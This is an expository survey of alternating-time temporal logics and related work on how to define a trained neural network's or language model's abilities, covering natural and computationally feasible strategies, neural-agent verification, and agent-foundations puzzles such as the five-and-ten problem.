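Suppose the doctor has no memory. She can order the test, see the result, and then go back to the patient, who looks the same as before. When she sees the result, she knows a memoryless strategy that will work, which is to give the indicated treatment whenever she sees the patient. So she can ensure that she will be able to cure him, and ⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩X⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩F cured is true at the start. But ⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩F cured is false, because a single memoryless strategy must choose the same action every time she faces the patient. She either orders tests forever or picks a treatment without knowing the result. The nested formula lets her choose a new strategy after reading the result,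 so that strategy can depend on the result even though she cannot remember it.

An agent with memory avoids this failure, so memory matters here even in basic ATL, unlike under perfect information. A language-model agent that has lost its earlier text may be in the doctor's position. It might pass a test of finding a fact and a separate test of using it, but still fail a task that requires both.

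The other direction fails even with perfect memory. In Bulling and colleagues' shell game, one player puts a ball in one of two open shells while a guesser watches, then turns the shells over. The guesser wins by picking the shell with the ball. While the shells are open, she can ensure a win by remembering where the ball is. Once the shells are closed, the two possible positions of the ball look the same. The standard definition evaluates a nested ability claim from the current state alone, ignoring what the guesser saw earlier, so under that definition she cannot ensure a win once the shells are closed. She can therefore ensure a win without being able to ensure that she will still be able to win one step later.

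Bulling and colleagues repair this by evaluating formulas at whole histories. For formulas about single agents, this change raises the checking time from exponential to one that no fixed stack of exponentials can bound. For coalitions, no algorithm can check every case under either definition. Jamroga considers the loss of laws like this one a main reason why verification is so hard under imperfect information.

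### From knowing to computing

Long before ATL, McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed three things that it could mean for a computer program to be able to achieve a goal. Jamroga quotes them:

- There is a sub-program that would achieve the goal if it were in memory and had control, and there is room for it in memory. The main program need not know that it exists.
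- There is such a sub-program, and the information in memory implies that it will work, by a proof that the main program can check.
- The main program's standard problem-solving procedure will find such a sub-program if it ever takes on the goal.

Jamroga matches the first of these with objective ability and the second with know-how. He says the logics he presents cannot express the third, because their models contain no problem-solving procedure. Two later approaches partly address this by counting only strategies that are simple enough, or fast enough, to use.

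### Rule lists of limited length

Real processes often have millions of states, and a function that assigns an action to each one can be too complicated for a person to follow. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone therefore use "natural strategies" in *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020). A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. The last condition is always ⊤ (true), so some rule always applies. Conditions may mention only what the agent can observe, so a natural strategy chooses the same action in situations that look the same to the agent.

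The complexity of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, not counting parentheses. The complexity of a coalition's strategy is the sum of the complexities of its members' strategies. The logic NatATL replaces ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤*k* γ, which means coalition A has a natural strategy of complexity at most *k* that ensures γ.

Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024), in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, give a strategy for buying coffee from a vending machine:

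| Condition | Action | Symbols in the condition |
|---|---|---|
| ¬coffee ∧ ¬selected ∧ ¬paid ∧ ¬error | select | 11 |
| selected | pay | 1 |
| ⊤ | idle | 1 |

The plan's complexity is 13, but this number depends on the modeller's vocabulary as well as the task. If the model had a proposition "ready" that was true exactly when the long condition is true, the same plan would have complexity 3.

Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone apply the measure to vVote, a voting system used in the Australian state of Victoria's 2014 election. After the election, voters can check their receipts against a public website. Because people skip tiresome security checks, the authors argue that we should ask how much security such a mechanism provides, and measure this partly by the complexity of the voter's strategy. For example, comparing two ten-character serial numbers takes more effort than comparing two-character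 ones.

For a fixed *k*, a program can check whether a suitable memoryless strategy exists in time polynomial in the size of the game, but the number of candidate lists grows exponentially with *k*. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, finding a good candidate takes more computation than checking one, so the paper uses a language model to propose strategies. With Qwen3-32B as the proposer, the combined system got 92% of its test outcomes right, and the experiments included bounds as high as *k* = 100. The ability to find these strategies belongs to the language model and its checker, since the NatATL formulas describe only whether the agents inside the game have a strategy.

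Rule lists also measure the wrong kind of difficulty for a task like addition. Two-digit numbers form 8,100 ordered pairs, with 179 possible totals. If each total is a separate action, any list that always gives the right answer needs at least 179 rules, and the obvious list, with one rule for each pair, has about 24,000 symbols. By this measure addition is much harder than buying coffee, although the method children learn at school is short. That method repeats steps and carries digits, which a list of fixed conditions cannot do.

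### Programs that run in limited time

Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, object that any particular *k* is arbitrary. If a recipe with 10 symbols is simple enough for buying coffee, why not one with 11, or 15? Their answer comes from complexity theory, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger.

They consider an infinite family of games, such as locks with longer and longer codes. A strategy is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It reads a description of the game and the agent's observations so far and outputs an action. It must be deterministic and halt on every input. An agent has *uniform ability* within a complexity class, such as polynomial time, if a single program wins every game in the family and its running time stays within that class. (This sense of "uniform"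 is separate from treating indistinguishable states alike.) An agent has *adaptive ability* if each game has a winning program, possibly a different one, and the running times of all these programs together stay within the class.

The running example is a coffee machine that serves *n* people. There are *n* choices, each either to request sugar or to skip. Alice makes the first half and Bob makes the rest. The machine counts the requests, *m*, and computes the *m*th Fibonacci number, F(*m*), where each number in the sequence is the sum of the previous two. The binary digits of F(*m*) determine who gets sugar. Bob's cup depends on the last digit, so his coffee is sweet exactly when F(*m*) is odd.

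Bob can always get sugar. He skips until his final choice and then computes F(*i*), where *i* is the number of requests so far. If F(*i*) is odd, he skips again. If it is even, he makes a request, and F(*i* + 1) is odd because two consecutive Fibonacci numbers are never both even.

How long this takes depends on Bob's program. The most obvious one computes each Fibonacci number from the previous two, recomputing the same values many times, so its running time grows exponentially. For *i* = 100 it would take more than 10,000 years at a billion steps per second. Storing intermediate results makes the time linear, and Dima and Jamroga mention a method that is faster still. Bob doesn't need to compute Fibonacci numbers at all, because F(*i*) is even exactly when *i* is a multiple of three. He has polynomial-time ability because a fast program exists, even if the only program he has thought of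 is the slow one.

Dima and Jamroga prove that the choice of complexity class matters. Their proof uses a game about logical formulas made of clauses, such as (*x* or not *y*) and (not *x* or *z*). A refuter secretly picks one clause. A verifier then declares variables true or false one at a time, and wins if this makes the clause true. Since she doesn't know which clause was picked, her strategy amounts to one assignment of truth values, and it is sure to win only if that assignment makes every clause true.

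One program can win these games for every formula that some assignment makes true, by trying all assignments in exponential time. A program that won them all in polynomial time would give a polynomial-time method for deciding whether any formula can be made true, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. On that assumption, the verifier has uniform ability in exponential time but not in polynomial time.

She does have *adaptive* ability in polynomial time, because for each formula there is a small program that already contains the right assignment and only has to read out the answers. The definition of adaptive ability does not count the work of finding that program. Dima and Jamroga study it because an attacker who can prepare a new attack for every new key length is still a threat.

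In general, no algorithm can decide whether an agent has a computationally feasible strategy. The proof for uniform ability takes any Turing machine and builds a family of games from longer and longer stretches of its run. Each game has one agent with one action, "idle", so it has no choices to make. The agent can ensure that the machine never reaches a halting state exactly when the machine runs forever, which no algorithm can decide in general. For coalitions of two agents, the question is undecidable even for a single game.

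Checking is possible for one agent in one finite game if the limit on the strategy's running time is linear or higher. Dima and Jamroga acknowledge that the reason is a little disappointing. If the agent has any winning strategy in such a game, it has one that runs in linear time, so the limit doesn't affect whether the agent can win.

### Whether an efficient strategy is one the network has

Unlike the robber, a language model that gives the wrong answer to 23 + 34 isn't missing any information, since both numbers are in the prompt. A strategy that answers every sum correctly is uniform, because different questions are different observations, and it succeeds in every state the model cannot rule out. By the strictest of the four readings, the adding model therefore knows how to add, even when the question is plain and it usually gets the sum wrong. The same reasoning implies that it knows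 how to find the prime factors of a 600-digit number, because the number determines its factors. Uniformity can rule out a strategy that relies on guessing a password absent from the input, but it cannot rule out one that always answers correctly when the question contains all the information needed.

A limit on running time handles some of these cases. It may exclude factoring, if no fast method exists, but it doesn't exclude addition, because the school method is fast whether or not the adding model has been trained. Dima and Jamroga state that their definition requires only that a winning strategy exist within the complexity class, not that the agent be able to verify that it wins. The definition also doesn't require the agent to contain the program or ever run it. The existence of an efficient way to add therefore doesn't show whether these particular weights implement one.

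Complexity classes are also difficult to apply to a given language model because they describe how running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily long, while the model accepts text only up to some maximum length. It can therefore be asked only finitely many questions, and a big enough lookup table could answer each of them quickly.

One could reply that the limit should match the network, so that Σ contains only the strategies that some network of the same design and size could compute in the same number of steps. The hardware and the design determine this limit, so it is not arbitrary in the way that *k* = 10 is. It also accounts for McCarthy and Hayes's condition that there be room in memory for the sub-program.

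This Σ is mostly useful for claims about what a model cannot do. If no strategy in it succeeds, then no setting of the weights would succeed either, so fine-tuning could not help. For example, a network whose weights take up one gigabyte has at most 2 to the power of eight billion possible settings. There are vastly more possible two-gigabyte files, so for nearly all of them, no setting of the weights would reproduce the file from a short prompt. A developer could rely on such a result as long as the background conditions stay the same. If the model may write out intermediate steps or call a tool, it has more computation available, and someone has to work out the limit again.

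The matched limit helps little with claims about what a model *can* do. A table of all 8,100 two-digit sums needs about eight kilobytes, far less than a modern language model, so perfect addition would almost certainly be in Σ for the adding model. It would also be in Σ for a network of the same design trained only on poetry, and for one with random weights. All three would have the same abilities, since Σ depends only on what they have in common. Even if some setting of the weights adds perfectly, training might not find it, just as a short rule list may exist that no search finds.

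People usually want to know whether the adding model's own procedure will arrive at the answer when it is given the task, which is closer to what Jamroga says his logics cannot express. In a trained network, the weights determine that procedure, so Σ would have to depend on the weights.

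## What ability means once a policy's weights are fixed

Taken literally, the weights of a trained network determine a single strategy, so a strategy set that depends on the weights seems to have only one member. This conclusion rests on three premises:

1. An ability claim means that some strategy in a set Σ ensures an outcome. Until someone specifies Σ, the claim is incomplete.
2. A network with fixed weights and fixed background conditions computes one policy. Whenever it receives the same text, it gives each possible next token the same probability as before.
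3. A policy is a strategy, because it covers every situation the system may meet.

The network therefore supplies one strategy, and any other member of Σ has to come from somewhere else.

A language model with fixed weights has a single strategy, even though it draws its tokens at random and could have written something different with the same weights. Similarly, "toss a coin and push if it lands heads" is a single strategy for robot 1 in the carriage game, even though it sometimes leads to pushing and sometimes to waiting.

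One could instead treat every token with a positive probability as an action open to the model. This usually makes the whole vocabulary available at every step. If the sampling method discards unlikely tokens, the list gets shorter and depends on the weights. However, users can change the cutoff, and a text can be very unlikely even if every token in it passes. If each of twenty tokens has a one-in-ten chance given the tokens before it, all twenty may pass the cutoff, but the model writes the whole sequence only about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

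The premises also hold for ordinary software, since a robot running a finished control program follows one strategy. Robot 1 has several abilities in Jamroga's model because the modeller has listed the moves that a program for it could use. An engineer who is still writing that program wants to know what those moves make possible. Once the robot is running, however, most of the strategies in Σ are programs it does not have.

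### If Σ contains only the trained policy

Let π be the policy that the network computes. Suppose that the network plays the part of agent *a*, that the game is in state *q*, and that Σ = {π}. Then:

1. The only strategy that could make ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ true is π.
2. So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is true exactly when γ is true on every path that can arise from *q* while *a* follows π.

Once the weights are fixed, "the model can ensure γ" means "γ always happens when the model runs, whatever the other agents do". "Can" then means the same as "does", so an agent can't have an ability that it doesn't use, such as the ability to push in a robot that has never pushed.

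The collapse also adds a law of logic. If *a* can ensure φ and can ensure ψ, then *a* can ensure both at once, because both are true on all the paths that π allows. Coalition Logic has no such law, since robot 1 can push and can wait but cannot do both at once. Changing Σ can therefore change the general rules of ability as well as what a particular agent can do, and Bulling and Jamroga prove that different notions of ability lead to different logics.

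For a stochastic policy, the probabilistic version is more informative. "The model can ensure γ with probability at least 0.9" means that γ has probability at least 0.9 when the model runs, whatever other agents do. If the background conditions include the prompt, the adding model can add when the prompt asks for written steps, because it is right 95% of the time. It cannot add when asked plainly, because its 20% accuracy is below the threshold. Nor can it add when told to answer wrongly, and in that condition it counts as no more able than a model that replies "7" to everything.

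Each of these claims only restates a test result. That is enough for a company that will never change its prompt or software and wants to know how often the answers will be right, but not for anyone who wants to predict what the model would do under another prompt. Such claims also don't distinguish between lacking an ability and not showing it.

### If Σ contains every possible policy

The opposite choice is to let Σ contain every function from the texts a model may receive to the tokens in its vocabulary. Take two models that have the same vocabulary and can receive the same texts, and put each in turn in the role of agent *a* in the same game. Then:

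1. Whether ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is true at *q* depends only on the game, *q*, γ and Σ.
2. The game, *q* and γ are the same for both models.
3. Σ is the same for both models, because it depends only on the vocabulary and the possible texts.
4. So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is true of the first model exactly when it is true of the second.

This proof doesn't use the weights. Training changes the weights but not the vocabulary, so by this definition a model has the same abilities before training as after it, which is the triviality result. "The model can write working malware" would mean only that working malware exists and is short enough for the model to output.

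On this reading, the adding model can add perfectly under all three prompts, because Σ contains a function that returns the right total for every sum. The model that always replies "7" can also add perfectly, for the same reason. Like the limit matched to a network's design, Σ does not depend on the weights.

According to *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018), the restrictions that logicians have studied most concern information and memory. These restrictions do not help either, because two models can be identical in both respects and still differ greatly in skill.

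### Policies within reach of the trained one

Enlarging Σ never takes an ability away from the agent. Among sets containing π, the collapsed reading therefore gives the fewest abilities, and the set of all functions gives the most. A useful sense of "can" for a trained network needs a set between these two that depends on the weights.

An obvious candidate for Σ is the set of policies reachable from the trained one by a limited change. Here π(*h*) denotes the probabilities that the network gives after the text *h*. If P is a set of permitted prompts, each prompt *x* in P gives a policy πₓ, where πₓ(*h*) = π(*x* followed by *h*). These policies form one possible Σ. Another is the set of policies that result from at most *n* steps of fine-tuning on certain data.

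Both sets avoid the collapse, because a model may have an ability that shows only under a prompt nobody has used yet. They also avoid triviality, because two models with the same vocabulary can respond differently to the same prompts. Suppose P contains the adding model's three prompts and the threshold is 0.9. As most people would agree, the adding model can then add, because it scores 95% with one of the prompts, and the model that always replies "7" cannot, because it ignores its prompt.

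The verdicts depend on P, though. If P leaves out the request for written steps, the adding model counts as unable to add. If P includes prompts that list the answers to all 8,100 sums, a model that can only copy from its prompt may count as able to add. Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. A few training steps may bring out something the network nearly does already, but long enough training on sums might teach addition to a network that had never seen a number.

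The definition of a small change to the weights also matters, because limiting how far the weights move does not limit how much the policy changes. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving those leading out of it moves the weights a long way but leaves every output the same. A much smaller change elsewhere could alter the answers.

The prompt can also enter the game in other ways, and this affects what the ability claim means even though the weights stay the same. If users are among the other agents and may type anything, "whatever everyone else does" includes telling the model to answer wrongly, so the adding model's worst-case success rate is zero. If the prompt is part of the strategy instead, only the best prompt matters, and the success rate is 95%.

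The definition of ATL works for any Σ, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these choices. Similarly, the person writing the formula can pick any number as the bound *k* on the length of a rule list.

### Agents already committed to a plan

Standard ATL also fits a trained network awkwardly because its agents can drop a strategy as soon as a formula mentions their abilities again. Several later logics keep the strategy in force, so at first they seem to suit a policy with fixed weights.

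In *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga illustrate the problem using an agent whose goal is to have a resource available whenever it needs it. In state 1, the agent can wait and stay there, or take the resource and move to state 2. It has the resource in state 2 for one step, then moves to state 3, where it remains forever without the resource.

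The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X *has* is meant to express that the agent can keep the resource permanently within reach. In standard ATL it is true in state 1, because the agent can wait forever and at every moment could take the resource in the next step. But taking it would mean abandoning the strategy of waiting that made the formula true, so the agent can keep the resource within reach only by never taking it.

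Ågotnes and colleagues change the definition so that a chosen strategy is binding. Once agent *a* has picked a memoryless strategy *s*, they evaluate the rest of the formula in an updated game where *a*'s only available action in each state *q* is *s*(*q*). The formula about the resource is now false in state 1. If *s* is to wait, the agent does not get the resource in the next step. If *s* is to take it, the agent soon arrives in state 3, where the resource is out of reach.

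They also define a version for agents with memory. Memory makes a difference here, unlike in basic ATL. An agent with memory in state 1 can ensure that it will be able to take the resource in the next step, because it can plan to wait once and then take it. A memoryless agent must do the same thing each time it is in state 1, so it cannot follow that plan.

Deploying a network with fixed weights is much like updating the game with π. But Ågotnes and colleagues prove that after a coalition C has committed to a strategy, every coalition C′ within C satisfies

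⟨⟨C′⟩⟩Xφ ↔ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Xφ

in every state that can still arise. The committed agents can therefore ensure exactly what is already inevitable given their commitment, and in the paper's words they have "no choice any more". This is the collapse again, as a theorem of the logic. The first ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ in a formula is no more helpful, because it ranges over all the strategies that *a*'s original repertoires allow.

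Binding commitments are more informative about everyone else. In *Strategic Commitment and Release in Logics for Multi-Agent Systems* (2008), Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga consider an operating system that should never let other processes crash the computer:

⟨⟨os⟩⟩G¬⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩F *crash*

The formula is meant to express that the operating system has an algorithm under which no group of processes can ever cause a crash. It fails to express this in standard ATL, where the algorithm has no effect on whether the second half of the formula is true. When the commitment is binding, the operating system keeps running the algorithm while the processes try to cause a crash. A deployed language model could take the place of the operating system, and its users the place of the processes. The question of what the users can bring about is then well defined, provided that the game lists what they may type.

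The paper itself criticizes irrevocable strategies as too rigid. An agent that adopts a strategy only to make something true in the next step remains bound by it forever. The truth of a formula also depends on which commitments are in force, not only on the game and the state. Permanent commitment describes a network whose weights nobody will change more accurately than it describes a person.

A more flexible approach keeps a strategy context, which is a record of the strategies that agents are currently following. *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts* (Laroussinie and Markey, 2014) gives the example of a server that controls access to a shared resource. The formula has to say that the server has a policy under which two clients never have access at once and each client always has some way of getting access eventually. A strategy context keeps the server's policy in place while the formula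 describes what each client can do. This extra expressive power makes checking slower, and for formulas with *k* nested claims about strategies, the time needed can grow as a tower of *k* exponentials.

However, if a formula mentions the server's abilities again, the server gets a new choice of strategy. *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (2025) explains informally that the strategies under consideration replace any that the context already contains for the same players. If the context records π for a language model, a new claim about what the model can ensure therefore covers every strategy that the game allows, as if the model had never been trained. Using strategy contexts instead of irrevocable strategies thus replaces the collapse with the earlier triviality.

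Strategy contexts at least allow both claims to be stated in one language. *ATL with contexts* (Troquard and Walther) defines one formula meaning that a coalition's current strategy ensures an outcome, and another meaning that the coalition has some strategy that would. If the outcome is "every sum gets the right answer", the first formula is false of the adding model when asked plainly, and the second is true. But the same is true of the model that always replies "7". Having both formulas prevents confusion between "does" and "could", but it doesn't separate a model that has learned something about addition from one that has not.

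A logic that Ågotnes and colleagues discuss as related work comes closer to what a trained network needs. Counterfactual ATL has names for particular strategies, and the formula C*ₐ*(σ, φ) means that φ would hold if agent *a* committed to the strategy named σ. By joining several such formulas with "or", one can state that at least one of the named strategies works:

C*ₐ*(σ₁, φ) ∨ C*ₐ*(σ₂, φ) ∨ C*ₐ*(σ₃, φ)

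Ågotnes and colleagues point out that a statement like this matches ordinary strategic ability only if every strategy has a name, which is not generally the case. For a trained network, this mismatch is an advantage. One could name the adding model's policies under its three prompts and leave out the functions it has no tendency to compute. If a probability threshold were added to the logic, the formula would be true because of the prompt that asks for written steps. A formal logic can therefore express the option between collapse and triviality, but only after someone has decided which policies to name.

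### Networks that perceive, with people who choose

Researchers who verify systems containing neural networks have faced a practical version of this problem. An early solution was to give the network a job that involves no choosing. In 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, introduced what they call neural interpreted systems, in which each agent has:

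- a private state, and a percept that holds what it has observed;
- an observation function, computed by a neural network, that produces the percept;
- a finite set of actions;
- a protocol, which lists the actions open to the agent for each private state and percept;
- a transition function that updates its private state after everyone has acted.

At each step the agents choose actions that their protocols permit, the world changes, and the networks produce new percepts. The network can influence what an agent may do next, because the protocol depends on the percept. But the protocol is ordinary hand-written code, so Σ contains the strategies this code allows.

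Akintunde and colleagues check formulas such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X*ᵏ*φ, which means that A can bring about φ at the *k*th step. They bound the number of steps because the unbounded problem is undecidable. Their tool turns each question into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can then determine whether any values satisfy all the inequalities.

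The translation is possible because the networks consist of weighted sums and simple units called ReLUs, which output *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Let M be a number larger than the size of any input that the unit can receive. A standard encoding describes the output *y* with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x*, *y* ≤ Mδ, *y* ≤ *x* + M(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first and third inequalities force *y* to be 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force *y* to equal *x*. So the inequalities describe the unit exactly, but they need one yes-or-no variable per unit.

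To test an ability, the tool searches for a starting state in which the agent lacks it. An agent cannot ensure safety in one step if the others can reply to each of its actions in a way that leads to an unsafe state. The program therefore needs a separate copy of the next state for each of the agent's actions, and variables that select the reply. If the agent has two actions, there are two copies after one step, four after two steps and 32 after five. Any solution to the program's inequalities is a counterexample, and if there is none, the agent has the ability in every permitted starting state.

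Akintunde and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also show that it is in coNEXPTIME, so a computer can confirm a suitable counterexample in exponential time. They leave open the exact difficulty between these bounds.

The test case has two aircraft on a possible collision course. Every second, a system called VerticalCAS advises each pilot how to climb or descend. It consists of nine neural networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units. If a pilot's climb rate already complies with the advisory, the pilot keeps that rate constant. Otherwise, the pilot can choose any acceleration listed in the protocol, and the experiments allowed two.

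The aircraft started 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation. One pilot was descending and the other climbing, and their altitudes differed by roughly 10, 30, 50 or 90 feet. One property was that the first pilot can ensure a vertical gap of more than 100 feet after *k* seconds, and a weaker one was that the second pilot cannot prevent such a gap.

Both the properties that held and the running time depended on the starting positions. When the second aircraft started about 50 or 90 feet above the first, the faster method for those cases checked five seconds of flight in under ten seconds. When it started about 10 feet above or 30 feet below, no method finished checking four seconds of flight within an hour. Even in the easier cases, the results cover only a fifth of the time before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

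The abilities in these results belong to the pilots. The networks are part of the equipment through which the pilots learn what is going on, and no strategy in Σ changes the advice a network gives. Even for the pilots, "can" has a broad meaning, because a strategy may permit several actions for the same private state and percept, and the choice among them may depend on the full state of the game. A pilot may therefore count as able to do something that requires her to choose differently in two situations that look the same to her.

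Two works similarly separate perception from decision-making in games where the next state depends partly on chance. In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), agents use neural networks to perceive and conventional rules to decide. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes the same kind of game and gives each agent a finite set of available actions. Here too, the actions belong to an agent that uses a network, and someone listed them beforehand.

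### Networks that make every choice

A network can also be the whole agent. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, study systems in which each agent's policy is a fixed function from its observation history to one action. A network with memory may compute this function. The environment can behave in different ways, and a property counts as verified if it is true on every path the environment allows from every permitted starting state.

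They state their properties in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually" but none for what an agent can ensure. By the collapse argument, adding one would make no difference, because when each agent's Σ contains only its own policy, "the agents can ensure φ" is true exactly when φ holds on every path. The system's definition includes a set of actions for each agent, but the checker explores only the actions that the agent's policy would take.

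Hosseini and colleagues use two methods for properties with a time limit. The faster one keeps track of the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have. It may lose information about how quantities are related, as a small example from the paper illustrates. A network receives two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, between 0 and 1 and updates its output *z* by

*z* ← max(0, *y*₁ − *y*₂ + *z*), where *y*₁ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) and *y*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₂.

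The output starts at 0, and *z* remains at 0 forever because *y*₁ can never exceed *y*₂. The first method considers the two quantities separately. Since *y*₁ can be as high as 1 and *y*₂ as low as 0, its upper limit on *z* rises by 1 at each step, and after three steps it can guarantee only that *z* is at most 3. The second method, which also uses mixed-integer programs, keeps the relations between the quantities and can prove that *z* remains at 0.

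For properties with no time limit, the paper shows that no algorithm can settle every case, but two techniques settle some. To refute "the agent eventually reaches its target", the checker looks for a path that misses the target and returns to an earlier state of both the environment and the agents' memories, since the system could repeat that loop forever. To prove "the agent always stays safe", the checker looks for a set of safe states that contains all the starting states and that the system never leaves.

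Such proofs can be more useful than a test score because they cover everything the environment might do, including situations nobody thought to test. For a network controlling a machine, that may be all an operator needs. But the proofs are about behaviour, not any agent's ability. Even a little fine-tuning changes the network's weights, and a proof that it never does something harmful then no longer applies.

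### Networks that look for strategies

A third role for a neural network is to search for a strategy that another agent could use. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, a language model proposes a rule list for a coalition, and a program checks it. If the program rejects the list but unrestricted ATL shows that some strategy exists, the model gets an explanation of the failure and another attempt.

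The ability here is the coalition's, and Σ consists of the rule lists within the complexity bound. An accepted list proves the ability, however the language model produced it. If the model finds no such list, the coalition may still have a strategy that the model missed. Unrestricted ATL can settle some of these cases, because a coalition with no strategy of any kind has no short one either.

The paper also contains evidence about the language model itself, but as test scores rather than a formula about ability. In 41 of 1,411 test cases, the model proposed a strategy that the checker rejected, and in another 72 it failed to find a strategy when one seemed possible, so its overall accuracy was 92%. This figure excludes another 51 cases in which the model's reply exceeded the limit of 8,192 tokens. Counting those as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89%.

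Before the final test, the authors revised the prompt about six times, using 200 development cases. Replacing the games' raw data format with a more compact one raised accuracy on those cases by about three percentage points. The language model's weights and the coalitions' abilities in the games did not change.

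## Where an agent's options come from

Unlike a bare policy, a planner considers several actions before it takes one, even if its code determines which one it takes. This may give a system with a single strategy more than one option. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what makes a physical system an agent, have used this idea to explain the word "could".

### Options as steps in a search

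In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks readers to explain "could" without related words such as "can", "possible" or "choose". His own explanation starts from a simple planning program. The programmer supplies a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. The program labels the starting state "reachable", works out where each action would lead from there, labels those states reachable too, and continues until it labels the goal.

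Yudkowsky thinks that human brains run an instinctive version of this search, and that "I could do that" is how the label feels from the inside. Someone who thinks she could break a window has found a path to it, because she can throw a rock and the rock would break the glass. The search treats the actions themselves as reachable because every path has to start with one.

Suppose a man's brain and the laws of physics together make it impossible that he will step off a cliff. Yudkowsky says that "he could step off the cliff, if he wanted to" is still true. The man's brain has to work out where the step leads before rejecting it, so the option is part of the process that rules it out. On this account, a system with fixed weights can do more than it actually does, provided that it really searches through options in this way.

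Yudkowsky distinguishes this "could", the planner's sense, from one that means only "has some probability". Many people could have a heart attack at any time, but could not have one whenever they wanted to. Similarly, a language model has some probability of writing the first scene of *Hamlet* by chance, but this doesn't show that it could write the scene in the planner's sense.

His account also helps explain "can't". In one of his examples, someone tries to cover a board of 24 squares with 12 dominoes. She may try arrangements for hours without learning whether a solution exists. But if she colours the squares grey and yellow so that every domino must cover one of each, and there are more squares of one colour than the other, she knows that no arrangement will work. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a failed search because it also covers the arrangements nobody has tried.

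However, a planner can wrongly label a room "reachable" if its model doesn't include the lock on the door. The planner's options are therefore closer to beliefs about its abilities than to the abilities themselves. The programmer still supplies the actions from which the search begins.

### Salamon's question about "would"

Anna Salamon argues that "could", "would" and "should" need explaining in terms of what an algorithm does. She defines a could/would/should algorithm as one that considers a list of alternatives, estimates the payoff from each, and takes the one with the highest estimate. People roughly fit this description, and so does game-playing software. Rivers and thermostats change the world without considering alternatives.

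Salamon thinks we explain nothing by saying that these algorithms do well because they face several real options and pick the best. In Salamon's view, such an algorithm is a physical system that goes through one sequence of movements, some of which we describe as "examining alternatives". If it is going to take action 1, then asking what would happen if it took action 2 means asking about something that cannot happen.

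She also points out that one can build an algorithm of this kind around any invented list of alternatives and payoffs. She asks what makes the lists people use in chess more useful than invented ones.

Her follow-up, *Decision theory*, uses Judea Pearl's causal networks, which are diagrams showing which variables directly influence others. To work out what would happen under a different action, one changes the action's value in the diagram, ignores its usual causes, and recalculates its effects. But Salamon finds at least three plausible ways to build a decision-maker from these diagrams, so they do not determine what "would" should mean.

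### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and affects it only through a controller, so he can treat the result as a function of the buttons he presses. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so her action is also a fact about that world. If she knows enough about herself, she may know what she will do before she has finished deciding.

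The main example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, where only the money matters. An agent that is certain that it will take the $5 assigns zero probability to taking the $10. If it tries to calculate what it would probably get, given that it took the $10, it has to divide zero by zero.

An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can go wrong even more strangely. Let A be the agent's output and U the amount it gets, so that U = 5 if A = 5 and U = 10 if A = 10. The agent has its own code and the code that determines U. It spends a fixed time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

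(A = 5 → U = *x*) ∧ (A = 10 → U = *y*),

where *x* and *y* are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

One would expect it to take the $10. But let P be the sentence (A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0), and suppose that the search is long enough:

1. If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
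2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well. In this logic, an "if–then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent did not take the $10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own logic can prove this by going through steps 1 to 3.
5. Löb's theorem states that if a logic of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
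6. So P is provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has proved that it would get nothing if it took the $10, and this is true only because it doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer for proofs only makes the agent more likely to find this one.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument blurs the difference between a sentence being provable and the agent finding a proof of it. Step 1 does require the agent to find the proof before time runs out, so Demski and Garrabrant claim the result only for sufficiently long searches. They also admit that they chose the agent's default action to make the example work. An agent that looked for the shortest proof about both actions would take the $10 here, but in a world that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be spurious.

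Another response is to leave the agent's source code out of the logic it uses. Step 4 then fails, because the logic can no longer prove what the agent would do after finding a proof. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observes that this works by bringing back a barrier between the decision process and everything else, which Alexei has and Emmy lacks.

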